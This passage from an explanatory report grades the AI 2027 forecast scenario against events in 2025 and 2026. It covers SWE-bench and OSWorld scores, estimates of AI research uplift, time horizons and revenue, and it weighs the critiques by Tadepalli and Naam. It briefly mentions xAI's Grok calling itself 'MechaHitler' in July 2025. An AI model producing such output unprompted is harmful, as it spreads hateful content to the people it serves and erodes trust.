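| Extend the recent growth of AI research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how automated its research tasks are | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
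| Keep only the AI Futures Model runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

These methods all start from METR's estimate or from data about Anthropic's own work, so if those are wrong, the dates will be wrong together. The February date also depends on a small set of unusual runs. Keeping them makes sense if the equations are right and only the settings were off, but a result to which the model gave such a low probability could equally mean that the equations are wrong. When the team also required a speedup of only 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later. The team considered both faulty settings and faulty modelling as explanations for its error but reached no firm conclusion.

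METR's estimate bears most directly on the two years that the December model had added for weaker early AI help. If METR is right, that help rose from the model's figure of about 10% at the end of 2025 much faster than the team expected, and at least some of those two years should be removed. The old interpolation bug would still be an error, and diminishing returns would still apply, which makes METR's figure more striking.

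Cotra explained why doubling the pace of capabilities growth requires a much larger speedup in labour. If better software and more training compute each normally supply half of that growth, and training compute stays on trend, software must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Allowing for uncertainty, she put the required speedup of software progress at two to three times. In a simple model where labour and experiment compute matter equally to software progress, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Since ideas get harder to find, the labour speedup must keep growing to maintain the new pace. She estimated that it would need to be about tenfold by now, close to the twelvefold speedup that Anthropic's staff reported informally.

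### Doubts about the November dates

The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but then changed his mind. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argued that METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

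He also found the reported labour speedups implausible, since they came from Slack polls that staff answered with emoji. By his calculation, a company with even a sevenfold speedup would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such trade-offs, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculated that this implies a labour speedup of about 1.3, which would make overall progress only 10% to 12% faster. He expected the true figure to be somewhat higher. The estimate also leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, so it understates the total speedup from AI.

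Tadepalli's numbers make the December correction look roughly right and the November revision look like an overreaction. The wider data don't rule out that view. If the acceleration is 1.4, as in METR's estimate with all developers, and AI accounts for 80% of it, the speedup due to AI is about 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so this is at the top of his range.

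*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the length of research tasks that AIs complete inside OpenAI and Google with the time horizons inferred from the same models' ECI scores. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Time horizons are therefore a poor guide to work inside these companies, though the comparison does not directly measure how much AI speeds up research as a whole.

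The forecast for TED-AI has the least support. METR studied AI research at one company, and its report contains no evidence on how quickly an AI that excels at research would match experts in other fields. Tadepalli noted that people who expect AGI late often think this step will be slow, because it may require data from outside AI research. Davidson (2026) made a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report*. He shifted strongly towards expecting earlier automation of AI research, but only moderately towards expecting progress to then keep accelerating up to superintelligence. He wrote that a doubling of the pace without a shortage of computing power counts against the strictest bottleneck theories, but that the shortage could still come later.

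## Grading AI 2027's predictions for 2025

Besides building a model, one can forecast AI by writing a detailed scenario and later checking how far events are ahead of or behind it. AI 2027 suits this because it gives numbers and dates for many small developments before the dramatic ones of 2027. Readers began checking these predictions within six months.

### The checks of autumn 2025

AI 2027's two benchmark predictions for mid-2025 were that AI agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document, and 85% on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software problems from real projects. In early October, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 62% and 82%. Days later, an agent built on GPT-5 reached 70% on OSWorld, about the level of a skilled person. The post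 concluded that the predictions had come true "late by weeks, not months".

Commenters disputed both scores. The 82% came from a setup in which the model makes many attempts in parallel and a scoring program picks one, and they doubted that AI 2027's prediction referred to this kind of setup. The OSWorld scores came from a revised version of the benchmark. One older model did better on the revised version and another did worse, so it was not clearly easier. One commenter added that a month is a long delay for a prediction made only four or five months ahead.

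The critics were right about SWE-bench. The best standard score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, still below the prediction for mid-2025. But early predictions like these cannot settle much. Another commenter noted that even a firm sceptic of AI 2027 would hardly have expected a bigger error over so few months, because sceptics and believers mostly disagree about what will happen in 2027.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the scenario's timelines supplement, had expected the Superhuman Coder (SC) to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did. This was partly because it thought AI companies might prefer selling products to speeding up their own research. In *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025), published on 19 October, FutureSearch judged that only Anthropic was concentrating on speeding up its research. OpenAI had moved towards consumer products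 such as its video app Sora, while Meta and xAI were working on AI companions. FutureSearch counted this as light evidence for a slower takeoff.

### How the team graded itself

The team published its formal grading on 12 February 2026, almost three months after the dispute over the title. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) covers events up to the end of 2025 and gives each of 15 numerical predictions a pace, where 1x means on schedule and 0.5x means half as fast as predicted. OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when the scenario came out. The scenario predicted a valuation of $500 billion by June 2025, but OpenAI reached it in October. The rise took about six months instead of the predicted two or three, and the team put the pace at 0.44x.

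The team then grouped the predictions into categories and averaged across the categories. This gave 58% to 66%, depending on the kind of average, which the team summarised as roughly 65%. Averaging the individual predictions gave higher figures, a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team preferred the category averages because 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power and would otherwise dominate the result. The team is most uncertain about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power, and it can track capability directly.

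That is a good reason, and the choice lowered the team's own score, but the headline figure still depends heavily on how one groups the 15 numbers.

To turn a pace into dates, the team stretched the scenario's calendar:

real months = scenario months ÷ pace

AI 2027's takeoff runs from the start to the end of 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would start after 32 months and end after 51, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. At the median pace of 84%, it would run from about May 2027 to July 2028. At the 65% pace with the AI Futures Model's slowdown in computing power and staff included, it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

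The calculation assumes that AI will progress at 65% of the predicted pace in 2027, as it did in 2025. But human researchers did most of the work behind the progress in 2025, while the scenario's events in 2027 depend on AIs improving themselves. A reader of the blog Second Thoughts objected that AI 2027 is two stories, an ordinary one up to early 2027 and then a huge jump, and that success with the first is little evidence for the second. The stretched dates would be too late if the feedback loop from self-improvement is strong, and far too early if it is weak.

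A pace below 1x was also to be expected, since Alexander had presented the story as a fast case from the start.

### The numerical results

| Measure | AI 2027's prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
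| 80% time horizon | Published curve | 0.66x pace |
| 80% time horizon | Corrected curve | 1.04x pace |
| AI R&D uplift | Rising to 1.9 by the end of 2026 | 17% pace |

The SWE-bench result surprised the team. Scores started at 72%, and the best model of mid-2025, Claude Opus 4.1, gained only 2.5 of the predicted 13 points. The LessWrong post had reported 80% for the same model, which shows how much the parallel attempts mattered.

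Computing power was mostly on schedule, except perhaps for the largest training run. In the scenario, OpenBrain's public model of late 2025 takes 10^27 arithmetic operations to train, about 50 times as many as GPT-4. The team's best guess was that no company had done a training run substantially larger than that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The team was very unsure, because companies no longer disclose such figures.

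Time horizons have two grades because the team misdrew its original graph, making the curve rise faster than the underlying model implied. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5 had an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes, and a reader replied that the graph showed four hours by the end of the year. Progress was 0.66x as fast as the published curve and 1.04x as fast as a central run of the April model that reaches SC in March 2027, as the scenario does.

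The lower grade is the fairer test of what the team published. The higher one shows that horizons were growing about as fast as in the April model's trajectory, but the team has since replaced that model. For the end of 2026, the April trajectory has an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, while a run of the December model built to match the scenario's speed has one of about a year, roughly 17 times as long. A measured horizon that is on schedule under the April model could therefore be far behind under the December one.

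### The uplift objection

AI R&D uplift got the worst grade. Second Thoughts argued that it was the most important part of the forecast, because the rest of the story depends on AI speeding up its own development. On this view, the 65% average, which comes largely from predictions about benchmark scores and data centres, hides the failure of the most important prediction.

Much of the low grade is due to a METR trial published after the scenario. METR randomly allowed or forbade open-source developers to use early-2025 AI tools on their tasks, and the tasks took longer when AI was allowed. The AI Futures Project then lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping in April 2025. Its new estimate for the end of the year was about the same as its old estimate for the start of the year.

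Second Thoughts had taken the 17% to mean that uplift was at 17% of the predicted level. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that it measured how fast uplift had grown, starting from the old, inflated estimate. Suppose the team had estimated in April that uplift was 1.12 and would reach 1.24 by December, but it was really 1.02 and rose to 1.14. Uplift would have grown by 0.12, as predicted. Measured from 1.12, however, the gain would be only 0.02, or about 17% of the predicted gain. Kokotajlo said the real case was similar, in that uplift had grown at about the predicted rate but had been lower than estimated throughout. Second Thoughts corrected its post.

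The reply explains the number but only partly answers the objection, because a lower line reaches any given level later, and the feedback loop depends on the level. The slope is also a guess. Lifland acknowledged that the team cannot observe uplift directly, and Kokotajlo wrote in the comments on the AI Futures Project post that "we really wish we had better estimates". By November 2026 the team had reversed its view and put AI's help with research ahead of the scenario's schedule, so either uplift grew very quickly in 2026 or at least one of the two estimates is badly wrong.

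### The story's other details

The team judged that most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 had proved correct. ChatGPT agent was released in July 2025 with an animation of the AI booking a trip, much like the scenario's burrito order, and such agents struggled to attract users, as the scenario had predicted. Coding agents did much better. By September, Claude Code was bringing in over $500 million a year, and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. The team gave itself little credit for correct statements that were already true in April 2025, such as the account of how companies train a model to follow a written specification.

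It also counted the prediction about biological weapons as on track, because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their official risk levels. A reader objected that these were precautions. Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the higher level, which is weaker than finding that its model would give terrorists substantial help.

AI 2027 was most clearly wrong about the size of the leading company's advantage. It gave the leader a three-to-nine-month lead over the other top American companies, but the team put the real gap at zero to two months. A lead that short would leave the company little time to slow down as it does in the "slowdown" ending. Kokotajlo also agreed with a reader that companies were releasing their best models much sooner than the story suggests. Shorter delays give outsiders a better chance of noticing when AI research speeds up.

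The prediction that chatbots would no longer misbehave unprovoked as badly as they had in 2023 and 2024 may also have been wrong. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Users had prompted some of this behaviour, so the team left open whether the prediction had failed.

### How other forecasters did

These results can be compared with a survey in which the AI Digest asked 421 people, around the end of 2024, to predict where AI would be a year later. Most worked in AI or had studied it, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people. The research group Epoch AI, the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project analysed the answers together.

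| Question | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

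Like AI 2027, the respondents overestimated SWE-bench scores. They also underestimated revenue about twofold, whereas AI 2027's forecast for OpenAI's revenue was close. Part of the respondents' error came from the survey, which gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But even if that figure had tripled, which was at the top of the growth rates many respondents had in mind, the result would have been only $19 billion.

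People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted one year of benchmark results about as well as those who expected it later, so the results did little to show which group was right about the long run. AI 2027's grades for 2025 are similarly limited as evidence about its later predictions.

### The regrading in 2026

The AI Futures Project's estimate of the pace of AI progress relative to the scenario rose during 2026. It was about 75% in July and 70% to 90% in August. At 75%, the 21 months until the scenario's takeoff begins become 28, which puts the Automated Coder (AC) in mid-2027. Kokotajlo also considered a pace of 60%, which puts the AC in early 2028.

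The rise partly reflects changes in grading. The team had dropped predictions whose dates had passed, including the mid-2025 benchmarks, so the SWE-bench miss no longer counted. It had also begun to grade uplift from public and internal models separately. Some of the rise also reflects faster progress. Lifland said that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario and that valuations, which had been at 44% of the predicted pace in February, were now about on trend.

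The biggest numerical miss was on public salience, meaning how many people name AI as a top concern. The survey the team had chosen showed no increase. The team still thought AI had become more prominent and wondered whether it had picked a poor measure. Respondents to the forecasting survey had also overestimated public concern.

In AI 2027's section on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority. The team saw no sign that this had happened. The scenario was more accurate about the technical gap, putting China's best models about six months behind the American leader when the measured gap was about seven. It was too optimistic about security. In the scenario, OpenBrain can keep out criminal hackers by mid-2026, but the team thought Anthropic and OpenAI had not met that standard.

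FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (April 2026) also noted China's absence but found an "unnerving number of parallels" elsewhere. In the scenario, an AI trained to code becomes a skilled hacker as a side effect, and the company keeps a later model internal. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious security flaws. Anthropic said this ability had emerged from general improvements in coding, and it gave only about 40 organisations access to the model. FutureSearch moved its SC forecast from 2032 to 2031. It admitted that it could not measure how much of a story had come true, and anyone looking for parallels will tend to find some.

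AI 2027 was unusual in predicting faster progress than occurred. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all underestimated AI progress. Those who overestimated it were mostly the heads of AI companies, and they did so only slightly.

### Do the horizons hold for real work?

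In November 2026 the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam also compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with the scenario's curve. He had already expressed scepticism about self-improving AI in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). Naam found that, at an 80% success rate, AI 2027's horizons were 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times Google's. His numbers imply that OpenAI's internal horizon was about 12 minutes. He added that this horizon had grown much more slowly between June and October than the scenario predicted.

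OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the source of his OpenAI data, supports him on reliability. In October, the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Results varied greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents failed 75% of the time at writing code for running models. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks of a few days. The two reports are compatible, because an agent can complete some tasks that take days and still fail at many shorter ones.

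The same data are weaker evidence that growth was slow. The 46% was double March's 23%, and OpenAI's researchers were giving agents more complex work as the agents improved, which would hold the success rate down.

An 80% threshold is also harsh when some tasks are impossible or badly described, as Naam's critics pointed out. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon could then be very short even if it handled most long tasks well. Naam also had little data from Anthropic, which may be ahead of both companies.

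AI 2027's curve was a prediction about METR's tasks, so company data on messier work cannot show that it was wrong. The data are relevant to whether long horizons on METR's tasks will lead to AIs that can replace a company's programmers. In METR's own tests in November, models were also weaker at judgement than at coding. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

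How much this matters depends on the horizon AC requires. If the 33-fold gap between inferred METR horizons and OpenAI's internal ones persisted, the one-year horizon Kokotajlo adopted in April would mean about 60 hours of real research work, or a week and a half. That seems too short for AI to replace a company's programmers. Lifland's December requirement of 125 years would mean nearly four years of real work, so it leaves room for a gap of this size.
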